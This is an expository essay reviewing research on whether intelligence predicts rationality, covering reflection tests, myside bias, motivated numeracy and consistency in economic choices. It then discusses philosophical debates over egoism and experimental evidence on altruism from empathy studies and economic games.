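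The study's biggest weakness is its measure of rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues left the medical problems out of their rationality factor because people who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers to them. Of the three remaining tests, the Linda-type problems were by far the most closely tied to the common factor, and the card problems were the least. "Rationality" in this study therefore mostly means reasoning about probability. If people who do better on three tests of a trait do worse on a fourth, the trait may not be a single thing. Stanovich and West also expect rationality to have many separate parts.

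Other studies that combine many tests have produced similar figures. Burgoyne and colleagues cite correlations of .61 between a set of decision-making tests and Raven's Matrices, .53 between a combined rationality score and SAT results (from an earlier study by Stanovich and West themselves), and .695 between Stanovich's 20-part rationality test and a short test of cognitive ability. The two camps therefore disagree less than the difference between .20 and .54 suggests. Intelligence weakly predicts a person's answer to one kind of puzzle, but it predicts her average over many kinds moderately well.

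### What a correlation of .54 leaves room for

Suppose that intelligence and rationality both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. Take people who are one standard deviation above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of 115 and higher than about 84% of the population. If the correlation is .54, their average rationality is .54 standard deviations above the population's. Individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of

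√(1 − .54²) ≈ .84

Someone in this group is less rational than the average person if they fall more than .54 / .84 ≈ .64 of these smaller standard deviations below the group's average. On a normal curve, 26% of people fall that far below. The same calculation for other correlations gives the following shares.

| Correlation | Below average in rationality at IQ 115 | Below average in rationality at IQ 130 |
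|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| .20 | 42% | 34% |
| .30 | 38% | 26% |
| .54 | 26% | 10% |
| .695 | 17% | 3% |

An employer who hired people for their high IQs would get a more rational workforce on average, but couldn't safely assume that any particular recruit was more rational than most people. That assumption would be safer for recruits with very high IQs if the higher estimates of the correlation between IQ and rationality are right.

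Correlations measure how people rank against each other, not how well they do. The average participant in Atlanta solved fewer than 1 in 10 of the card problems, so someone could score well above average and still get most of them wrong. Even with a correlation of 1, the most intelligent people would be the most rational but might still make plenty of mistakes.

### The twin study

Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, describes a study in which the psychologist Timothy Bates argued that rationality is not an ability separate from intelligence. Bates analysed 1,570 Australian twins' scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-finding, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains the bat-and-ball problem. A single general factor accounted for all of the scores, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not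 improve the model.

Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate how heritable a trait is by comparing how similar each kind of pair is. Bates found that scores on the reflection test were highly heritable and that much of their overlap with intelligence was genetic. He called the test "a great little IQ test". He thinks people make irrational mistakes mainly because they fail to notice what information they have and apply simple logic to it, and that intelligence tests already measure these abilities.

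This conclusion depends on whether the Cognitive Reflection Test is a good measure of rationality. Many psychologists suspect that it mostly measures skill with numbers. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) separated rejecting the tempting answer from calculating the right one, and found that test scores depended more on the calculation. *What is the CRT?* (Welsh, 2022) describes a growing consensus that the test overlaps heavily with numerical and other abilities.

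Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight reflection problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. The team included Shane Frederick, who devised the cognitive reflection test, and critics who had called it just another maths test. In one reflection problem, Rachel is both the 15th tallest and the 15th shortest girl in her class, and the question is how many girls there are. The answer is 29, but more people said 30 than 29. The ordinary problems had no tempting wrong answer.

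The reflection and maths scores correlated at .88 after correction for measurement error, but a model with two separate abilities fitted the data better than a model with one. Reflection scores predicted how well people did arithmetic less accurately than maths scores did, but they were better at predicting people's patience, their attitudes to risk, some of their beliefs, and their answers to trick questions without any maths. The researchers then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again, so people no longer needed the habit of checking their answers. The average reflection score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, and the new scores behaved more like maths scores.

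Reflection seems to be a separate trait, but the test measures only a little of it along with a lot of ordinary ability. Meyer and colleagues needed a large sample, a longer test and a matched set of maths problems to detect it. Bates had about a third as many participants and a shorter reflection test, so he could easily have missed it. His result is good evidence that this test measures mostly intelligence, which also weakens any attempt to use it to show that clever people are irrational. But he did not test whether his participants would fall for the Linda problem, judge evidence fairly or stick to their plans.

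### When nothing signals the problem

In some experiments, the correlation between intelligence and rationality almost disappears. For example, one group might read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, while another reads that 400 of the 600 will die. The facts are the same, but people tend to like the treatment more when they read about the lives saved. Psychologists call this a framing effect. This experiment has a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both.

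*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These biases include framing effects, the Linda error and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Stanovich and West describe most of them as "quite independent" of intelligence in between-subjects designs.

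In Atlanta, by contrast, people's scores on Linda-type problems correlated .39 with Raven's Matrices. Those participants saw both statements side by side, so anyone who knew the rule had a good chance of noticing that it applied. Someone who rates the likelihood of a single statement has nothing to compare it with. Intelligence can help people choose between two conflicting answers, but it may not help them notice the conflict on their own.

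Intelligence helps people avoid some biases. For example, Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to "probability matching". Suppose 70% of the cards in a pack are red and you have to guess the colour of each card before seeing it. If you always guess red, you will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red 70% of the time and black 30% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3). The task mainly requires working out the best strategy, which more intelligent people do better.

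A reasonable objection to the between-subjects results is that they could miss a modest difference between higher and lower scorers when all of them are university students. Each person sees only one version, so researchers can't calculate how biased that person is and have to compare the size of the effect in the two groups. But between-subjects designs are closer to everyday life. A patient usually hears about an operation in terms of either survival or death, and has to think of the other description herself.

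### Choices with money at stake

Most of these experiments use puzzles that psychologists wrote to trip people up. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, studied choices that contained no trap. Each of their 249 participants, most of them students, made 250 choices between two stocks. Each time, they saw four predictions about each stock and how often the source of each prediction was right. They earned 4 cents for every choice that made the best use of this information.

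Suppose that one source, right 90% of the time, favours stock A, and three others, each right 65% of the time, favour stock B. If the sources make their mistakes independently, A is the better choice, even though the majority favour B. The odds that the first source is right are .90/.10, or 9 to 1. The odds for each of the others are .65/.35, or about 1.86 to 1, and three of them together give 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1.

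People's average earnings imply that they made the best choice about 85% of the time. Those with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did better, with a correlation of .32. When Glöckner and Jekel considered reflection and intelligence together, intelligence predicted performance about twice as strongly, and the remaining effect of reflection was small enough to be due to chance. So intelligence helps even when there is no tempting answer to resist. People who took longer over their choices also did better, whatever their scores on the other tests.

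The participants also chose between a safer and a riskier lottery ten times, as the riskier one steadily improved. Someone with stable preferences should switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one only once. With a 40% chance of the top prize, the safer lottery paid €1.76 on average and the riskier one €1.60. At 50%, the averages were €1.80 and about €1.98. A cautious person might still choose the safer lottery at 50%, but it is inconsistent to take the risk at 40% and refuse it at 50%. On this and a similar test, people with higher reflection scores were more consistent, again with a correlation of .32.

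Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested coherence on a larger scale in "Who Is (More) Rational?" (2014). More than 1,000 adults from a panel of Dutch households repeatedly divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, chosen at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. Suppose a woman's whole budget is worth 100 in the red account or 50 in the blue one, and she splits it to get 20 red and 40 blue. Next time the rate is reversed, and she chooses 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, she could have made her other choice with a fifth of her budget left over. If she prefers more money to less, no stable set of preferences explains both choices.

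People with more education and higher incomes made fewer such mistakes, though education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence. Among people with similar incomes and education, those who were one standard deviation more consistent also had 15% to 19% more household wealth. These results are some of the best evidence that coherence matters outside the laboratory. But the study doesn't show whether consistency makes people wealthier or whether something else, such as an interest in money, leads to both. Someone can also be perfectly consistent while following a bad plan, such as putting everything in the red account every time and ending up with nothing half the time.

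### Are intelligent people better at defending their own side?

Myside bias seems to have very little to do with intelligence. Stanovich and West told one group of people about a German car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. When another group read that the car was an American Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, only 51% supported the ban. The gap was just as large among participants whose intelligence was above the study's average as among the rest.

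Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call myside bias an outlier because most other biases correlate with intelligence in at least some experiments. Myside bias isn't related to how open-minded people say they are, either. People who agree that one should always consider evidence against one's opinions are no better than other people at doing so when they care about the opinion.

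A stronger claim is that intelligence makes the bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons to believe what they want. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed people the results of an invented study of a skin cream and asked whether the cream made a rash better or worse. A reader's comment below *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives one version of the table:

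| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream helped, because 75 of the 298 people who used it got better (25%), compared with 21 of the 128 who didn't (16%). People who look only at the biggest number in the table, the 223 users whose rashes got worse, may wrongly conclude that the cream does harm. Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of a study of gun control, with cities in place of patients. The researchers also varied the labels, so that sometimes the right answer was that gun control worked and sometimes that it backfired.

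With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better. With gun control, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed most along political lines. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, with numerate people accepting the tempting answer if they like it and working until they find the mistake if they don't.

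Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three studies with mixed results. Kahan argued that many of the failures were poor tests of his claim. In emails reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate*, he told Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman, who had reported a failure in 2017, that their participants were too few and too similar in politics and numerical ability. Sloman admitted that the sample was small and included few conservatives, but pointed out that each person had solved more problems and that the results went in the opposite direction from Kahan's.

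Kahan was right about that study. According to another comment on the post, it had only 55 participants, far too few to test whether numeracy works differently for welcome and unwelcome answers. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the same numbers in the table and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

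People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. The gun control results leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. Politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and about 2 points among the more numerate half, although with fewer than 500 people per topic this could be chance. Only the results on taxes looked anything like Kahan's, and they were not statistically significant.

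Some of what looks like political bias could be a reasonable use of prior knowledge. Someone who already has good evidence that gun control reduces deaths should be suspicious of a table that suggests the opposite. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore asked people about their prior beliefs on each topic. Answers that matched these beliefs were about 6 points more accurate, but political identity still made a difference of about 8 points. Neither effect depended on numeracy.

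The claim that intelligence makes myside bias worse therefore has weak support, at least in the experiment that made it famous. Studies using other methods have had mixed results. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) reviews research in which reflective or scientifically literate people were more, equally or less biased than others. The evidence that intelligence fails to remove the bias is much stronger. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people got more answers right, but across all five topics their politics affected them as much as it did everyone else.

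Marin and colleagues also asked 1,325 Finns to rate bad arguments, such as the argument that nuclear power is wrong because splitting atoms is unnatural. People who did better on a reflection test rated bad arguments somewhat lower overall (a correlation of −.29). But the more people supported a proposal, such as legalising cannabis, the lower they rated bad arguments against it (correlations of −.47 to −.61 across the five topics). They also rated bad arguments for it more highly, but this link was weaker (.16 to .38). The participants were volunteers and unusually well educated, so these figures may not hold for everyone.

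Myside bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. Stanovich and Toplak report that someone who is very biased about one issue is often not very biased about another, while some beliefs produce a strong bias in most people who hold them. They distinguish convictions, which people are emotionally committed to, from ordinary beliefs about facts. For example, you would accept being told that roses on another planet are always brown, but you would argue if told that left-handed people there are morally inferior. A test of general ability can't detect a bias that varies with the subject.

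They also doubt that myside bias is always irrational. Someone who gives up a belief can lose her friends, so keeping it may serve her goals even if the evidence is against it. Myside bias can also be a reasonable way to reach the truth. A doctor who reads that a sugar pill cures cancer should check the study more carefully than one with unsurprising results, because most of what she already believes about medicine is true. A conspiracy theorist who checks unwelcome evidence just as carefully will stay wrong for longer, because most of his beliefs are false, and being intelligent won't necessarily help him notice.

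## Does being rational mean pursuing one's own interest?

Tests of rationality usually leave people's goals up to them, but some economists have assumed that everyone pursues their own interest. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth called it the first principle of economics that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest", a claim Amartya Sen criticized in *Rational Fools* (1977). On Edgeworth's view, someone who reasons well looks after herself, and someone who gives money to a stranger has either miscalculated or expects something back.

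Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare, and wants everything else as a means to it. Rational egoism is the claim that a person ought to do something if and only if it is best for her, and because it is best for her. A woman who gives away her savings purely for the recipients' sake would disprove psychological egoism, but a rational egoist could still say she acted irrationally.

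In the expected-utility formula, U can measure anything a person values. Rational egoists put her own benefit in its place. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of an act with a 90% chance of bringing someone a benefit B and a 10% chance of costing him twice as much. His expected benefit is

0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B = 0.7B

A rational egoist thinks he should do it unless something else offers him more, whatever happens to everyone else.

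### The case for egoism

Psychological egoists can point to a lot of ordinary behaviour. We use rewards and threats of punishment to get people to do things, and apparent kindness often turns out to have a selfish motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion said he had just refuted himself. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the mother pig worrying about them.

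Psychological egoism can also explain some cases that seem to contradict it. A weak-willed smoker can still be trying to promote her own welfare, but failing. A nurse may devote her life to her patients because nothing else makes her as happy. A single motive is also a simpler explanation than several, though that counts for little unless it explains people's behaviour equally well.

Rational egoism has a different appeal, because self-interest seems to need no further justification. If a man says he is taking a job because it will make him better off, hardly anyone asks why that matters, but if he says he is taking it because it will benefit blue-eyed people, we want to know what is so special about them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known defence of this asymmetry in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it obvious that the difference between one person and another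 is "real and fundamental". A woman feels her own toothache, for example, and not her neighbour's. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this difference should have no bearing on what a person ultimately aims at.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a gap in this defence. Utilitarians, who think that everyone's happiness matters equally, agree that people are separate and that each feels only her own toothache. But they deny that her own toothache should therefore matter more to her. Sidgwick's argument is better at showing that egoism is hard to refute than at showing that it is true.

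Egoism is also less ruthless than it sounds. Kraut (1998) notes in *Egoism and altruism* that cooperating with others is often the best way to promote one's own good. If an egoist breaks her promises whenever it benefits her, people will soon stop accepting them. But the benefits of cooperation give her no reason to rescue a drowning stranger if he can never return the favor and nobody is watching.

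### When every choice counts as self-interested

Some people defend psychological egoism by arguing that anyone who does something on purpose does it because she wants to, so she is always satisfying her own desires.

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler gave a good argument against counting every action on one's own desires as self-love. By that definition, nobody can act from anything else. But a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage has a different motive from one who "runs upon certain ruin" to help a friend or take revenge on an enemy. If we call both motives self-love, we will need new words to tell them apart.

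If every deliberate choice is self-interested, then a woman's choice is self-interested whether she gives €50 to a flood appeal or decides to keep the money. Nothing she does could count against the claim, so the charity can't use it to predict whether she will donate.

Economists can make the same mistake with the word "utility". They often infer people's utilities from their choices. As Sen observed, a person can then hardly fail to maximise her own utility unless her choices contradict each other. This tests whether her choices are coherent, and a woman who consistently gives away half her income passes. It becomes a claim about self-interest only if someone assumes that her utility is the same as her welfare. *Rational Fools* describes a definition of rationality that requires the pursuit of self-interest as "arbitrarily narrow", but Sen didn't think the definition mattered much, and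 it doesn't change how many people are unselfish.

Psychological egoism can be a substantive claim. The version worth discussing would be false if even one person had one ultimate desire for something other than her own benefit, and that desire wouldn't have to be noble. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in a cathedral, and who might arrange in his will for it to happen after his death, when he could no longer enjoy it.

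Butler thought he could refute this version too. Eating food gives us pleasure and swallowing a stone doesn't, because we have an appetite for food. So the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. Many philosophers considered this the end of the matter, but Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson found a hole in it. Butler showed that a desire for food comes before the pleasure. He didn't show that the desire for food is ultimate. The egoist can put another step at the beginning:

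desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's argument does refute the popular claim that someone who feels good after helping a friend must have helped in order to feel good. She may feel good because her friend is all right, which is what she wanted.

### Can reasoning tell us what to want?

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argued that people can use reasoning to learn what is true and what causes what, but that reasoning can't by itself make them want anything. A merchant who wants to pay his debts adds up his accounts to find out how much he owes. If he didn't care about paying, knowing the total wouldn't motivate him to pay.

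For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't achieve it. He accepted some startling consequences. It isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to "chuse my total ruin" to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. Nor is it contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. (The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, owes a lot to this view.)

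If Hume is right, rational egoism is false, since a person who doesn't put her own welfare first has made no error of reasoning. But his argument applies to a vandal as well as a saint, so it doesn't show that anyone ought to be unselfish.

Many philosophers think Hume was too permissive about desires. Parfit imagines someone in agony that will end for good in a minute. Pressing a button would stop the pain at once, but the pain would return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. Someone who understood this but pressed the button because he cared only about the present would seem irrational, despite making no factual mistake. Parfit therefore prefers the view that some desires are irrational in themselves. The question for the egoist is then whether concern for other people is one of them.

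Parfit argues that being rational doesn't require pursuing one's own interest, using a case he calls "My Heroic Death". He chooses to die painfully to save several other people. He knows the facts, he is thinking clearly, and saving them is what he most wants to do. If he let them die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living, so an egoist can't give the usual explanation that he is avoiding years of guilt. A rational egoist has to call his choice irrational, and so has to accept the implausible claim that it is less rational to care about several lives than about one's own. Parfit adds that a composer may want most to write a masterpiece, or a scientist to make a great discovery, and that these desires are no less rational than a desire for one's own welfare.

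### Duty, self-interest and the present

Egoism seemed rational to Sidgwick, but he found it just as evident that one person's happiness is no less worthy of pursuit than another's. These two principles sometimes recommend different actions. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, describes them as "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality".

In practice, duty and self-interest mostly agree. Sidgwick thought that in any tolerable society, people who do their duty generally benefit from it in the long run. The law punishes some wrongs, neighbours punish others by gossiping, and people feel guilty about a few more. But he admitted that nobody could show from experience that duty always benefits the person who does it, and the more closely he examined these penalties, the less he believed it. A God who rewarded virtue would make duty and self-interest always agree, which may be why the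 conflict had worried earlier Christian writers less, but Sidgwick was not willing to assume that such a God exists. The first edition of his book ends gloomily, and *The sanctions of utilitarianism* quotes his verdict that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos".

A century later, Parfit argued that Sidgwick had conceded too much to egoism. Egoists say a person may favour herself over other people but may not favour the present over the future. Suppose a young woman doesn't care at all about having a good pension, although she knows she will when she is old. Egoists say she ought to save anyway. Parfit compares egoism with two rivals, each of which treats favouring oneself and favouring the present in the same way.

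| View | May she favour herself over others? | May she favour what she wants now? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theory (rational egoism) | Yes | No |
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |

The egoist has to answer both the moralist and the person who acts only on present desires, and any argument strong enough to defeat one seems to help the other. When a moralist asks her to make a sacrifice for strangers, she replies, "Why should I? Their happiness isn't mine." But when she tells a young woman to save for a pension, the young woman can reply, "Why should I? That isn't what I want now." If the egoist answers that a benefit is just as good whenever it comes, the moralist can add that it is also just as good whoever gets it.

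The philosopher David Brink has developed egoists' reply to the charge that their view is arbitrary. A woman who saves for her old age will get the money back with interest, but she won't if she gives it to a stranger. Other times therefore differ from other people in a relevant way, because a person is compensated for her sacrifice only if she is the one who later benefits. The reply is reasonable, but it is less useful against the young woman with no interest in her pension, since she doesn't currently want the compensation. Parfit also challenged the idea that a person's connection with herself at 80 is as deep as it seems. If shared memories, goals and character are what matter, a 20-year-old may have less in common with her future self than with her sister.

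The present-aim theory allows for long-term concerns, because a person's present desires can include a wish to have enough money at 80, to see her children do well, or to end malaria. Parfit doesn't claim that it is irrational to care more about oneself, only that rationality doesn't require it. A later article, *Conflicting reasons* (Parfit, 2016), argues that self-interested and impartial reasons can be weighed against each other, but only imprecisely. We often have good enough reason to do what is best for ourselves and also good enough reason not to.

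### How self-interest can backfire

Someone who always does what is best for herself may end up worse off than someone who doesn't. Parfit imagines breaking down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver will take him home if he promises to pay a large reward when they arrive. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there. If he were someone who kept his promises even when keeping them was worse for him, the driver would have taken him home.

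Butler made a gentler version of this point. He argued that people get most of their happiness from things other than themselves, such as friends, food and music, and that someone who keeps checking whether he is getting enough out of these things will enjoy them less.

Neither example refutes rational egoism. An egoist can consistently advise people to become trustworthy or take up the cello because it will be good for them. Parfit agrees, and gives the example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was therefore rational, even though it made the man irrational. But the examples do show that one can't tell how well a person's life will go from how single-mindedly she pursues her own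 interest.

### Sen's fools

Sen argued that Edgeworth's "economic man" would be bad at ordinary life. In one of his examples, a stranger asks a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, planning to open the envelope and check for anything valuable. Both pursue their own interests efficiently, but neither can rely on the other even for simple help.

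Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you have sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are prepared to do something about it, you have a commitment. An economist can fit sympathy into a theory of self-interest by counting other people's welfare among the things that affect your own. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) therefore calls sympathy "less seditious" than commitment, which may lead a person to choose something she expects to leave her worse off.

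Sen also tells a story about this. One boy invites another to choose between two apples and is annoyed when the other takes the larger. The second boy asks which he would have taken, and he says the smaller. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy has no complaint if he would have chosen the small apple because he enjoys seeing others eat well. But he does have one if he would have chosen it out of politeness, because then he was willing to accept the small apple but didn't want it.

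An economist could say that the boy values politeness and include it in his U. His choices may then be coherent, but U no longer measures how well off he is, which was Sen's point. Sen also denied that commitment is unthinking loyalty. A person who wants to do right by others often has to reason harder, because she must work out how her actions will affect them.

### Do people ever help for someone else's sake?

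From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the matter by experiment. People who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. Egoists explain this by saying that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and helping puts a stop to it. Batson reasoned that if people only want to stop feeling bad, they should help less when they can walk away.

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks and find them very unpleasant. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape. Each participant could take her place. Half the participants had to keep watching the shocks if they refused, and the other half could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire showing that Elaine's values and interests were either much like the participant's or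 quite different.

| | Share who took Elaine's place: hard to leave | Share who took Elaine's place: easy to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 64% | 18% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 82% | 91% |

When Elaine seemed different, most people helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, and left if they could, as the egoist predicts. When she seemed similar, nearly everyone helped, whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 women, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person, but later experiments found the same pattern.

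Batson also tested other egoistic explanations of why people with high empathy help. They helped just as much when they believed that nobody would know, which suggests that they weren't trying to avoid disapproval. Batson gave some of them a good excuse not to help by telling them that few others had volunteered, and they still helped, which suggests that they weren't trying to avoid guilt either. If they had wanted the glow of having done a good deed, they should have been disappointed to learn that the problem had gone away without them. But their mood depended on whether the person still needed help, not on whether they had provided it.

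An egoist can object that people who leave the room still remember what they saw there. To test this, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker (2009) led some participants to expect that they would soon forget about the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) suggested that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is in a sense helping oneself. If that means people literally confuse themselves with the other person, their behaviour doesn't show it, because the participants who volunteered to take Elaine's shocks knew that they, not she, would feel them.

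Sober and Wilson thought the experiments left room for egoism, so they argued from evolution instead. A parent who cares for her baby only to relieve her own distress has to notice the baby's trouble, feel bad about it, and believe that helping is the best way to feel better. A parent who simply wants the baby to be well can skip some of these steps. Her motivation has fewer ways to fail, so natural selection should have favoured it. This argument is plausible but not decisive. Evolution often relies on feelings to drive behaviour, such as fear to make us run away. It also doesn't always produce the most reliable design. For example, we have only one liver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes, although a spare would be more reliable.

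The experiments ruled out the obvious egoistic motives, but they can't rule out every one, since someone can always think of another. Still, an egoist who has to keep inventing new motives is in a weak position. Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is much easier to defend. He held that people act unselfishly only now and then, mostly when they give up little and help others a lot, or when they are helping family or friends.

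### Giving money away and turning it down

Economists have measured how much people will give up for strangers. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A player who cares only about her own earnings gives nothing.

In "Dictator Games: A Meta Study" (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave away everything. People gave more when the recipient seemed deserving and less when they had earned the money themselves. Students, who take part in most of these experiments, gave less than other adults.

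Giving in dictator games is evidence against the claim that everyone is purely self-interested, but not all of it is generosity. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let dictators with $10 take $9 and leave instead, in which case the other person would never learn that there had been a game. About a third accepted. They could have stayed and kept all $10 if they cared only about money, or shared it if they wanted the other person to have some, so they probably paid the dollar to avoid looking or feeling mean. John List (2007) found that far fewer people gave anything when the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player.

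In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone interested only in money would accept any offer above zero. But Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004), who combined results from 37 papers, found that first players offered 40% of the money on average and second players refused about one offer in six. In many experiments, people turn down offers of less than 20% about half the time.

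A large offer isn't necessarily kind, since a selfish player will also offer enough to avoid a refusal. Refusals are better evidence of people's motives. If a woman turns down $2 out of $10 from a stranger she will never meet again, she gives up $2 to make sure he loses $8, which is neither self-interested nor benevolent. Butler had already noticed that revenge is no more selfish than friendship, because both can lead people to ruin themselves over somebody else.

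There are limits to how much people will pay to reject a low offer. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in north-east India with stakes as high as 1,600 hours' wages. At the highest stakes, almost nobody rejected even a small share.

### Sharing the pot

Public goods games test whether people will contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as a clean river. Four players each have 100 units and secretly choose how much to put into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in.

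If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and each player ends with 200. If one player keeps her 100 while the others contribute, the pot grows from 300 to 600. Each player gets 150 of it, so the free-rider ends with 250 and the others with 150.

| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – |
| 3 | 150 | 250 |
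| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | – | 100 |

Each unit a player puts in the pot is doubled and split equally among the four players, so she gets back only 0.5 for every 1 she contributes, whatever the others do. A player who wants only money should therefore contribute nothing, and four such players end with 100 each when they could have had 200.

John Ledyard's 1995 review of these experiments found that people typically contribute between 40% and 60% of their money when they play only once or in the first round, and that contributions fall if they keep playing. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) found one reason for the decline by asking 44 students how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. About half gave more if others did, though usually a little less than the others' average, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others gave. A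 group that contains both kinds of people will gradually stop contributing, even if most of its members would have liked to continue.

Some of the giving comes from confusion. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) had people play the game with computers, which don't benefit from anyone's generosity. Many participants still gave more when the computers gave more. They may have misunderstood how to make money, or carried over a habit from dealing with people. Average contributions therefore overstate how much people care about the other players.

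### Does thinking make people more selfish?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in "Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed" (2012) that people may be generous at first and become selfish when they work out that free-riding benefits them. They suggested that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits us in everyday life, where we meet the same people again. Only someone who stops to think will notice that the habit doesn't benefit them in a game with strangers.

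In a four-player public goods game, people who decided quickly gave more than those who decided slowly. Because quick deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, the researchers also told some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. Those told to decide quickly gave more.

Twenty-one laboratories repeated this experiment in 2017, with more than 3,000 people in total. People told to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait, which is practically no difference. When the laboratories left out everyone who had missed the time limit, as Rand and colleagues had done, those told to hurry gave about 10 percentage points more.

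The second comparison is misleading because it leaves out the people who were told to hurry but took too long, about two-thirds of that group. Suppose that half of all people are fast and give 80 units, the other half are slow and give 50, and the instructions make no difference. Each group then gives 65 on average. Leaving out the slow people in the group told to hurry raises its average to 80. Nobody is left out of the other group, because fast people can wait, so its average stays at 65. Hurrying then seems to add 15 units, even though it had no effect on what anyone gave.

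Rand combined 67 studies that tried in various ways to make people rely more on intuition, and reported in 2016 that intuition increased cooperation when people had nothing to gain from it. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) looked at 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a smaller effect. It came entirely from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, and the others together showed no clear effect. Those instructions may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted to see.

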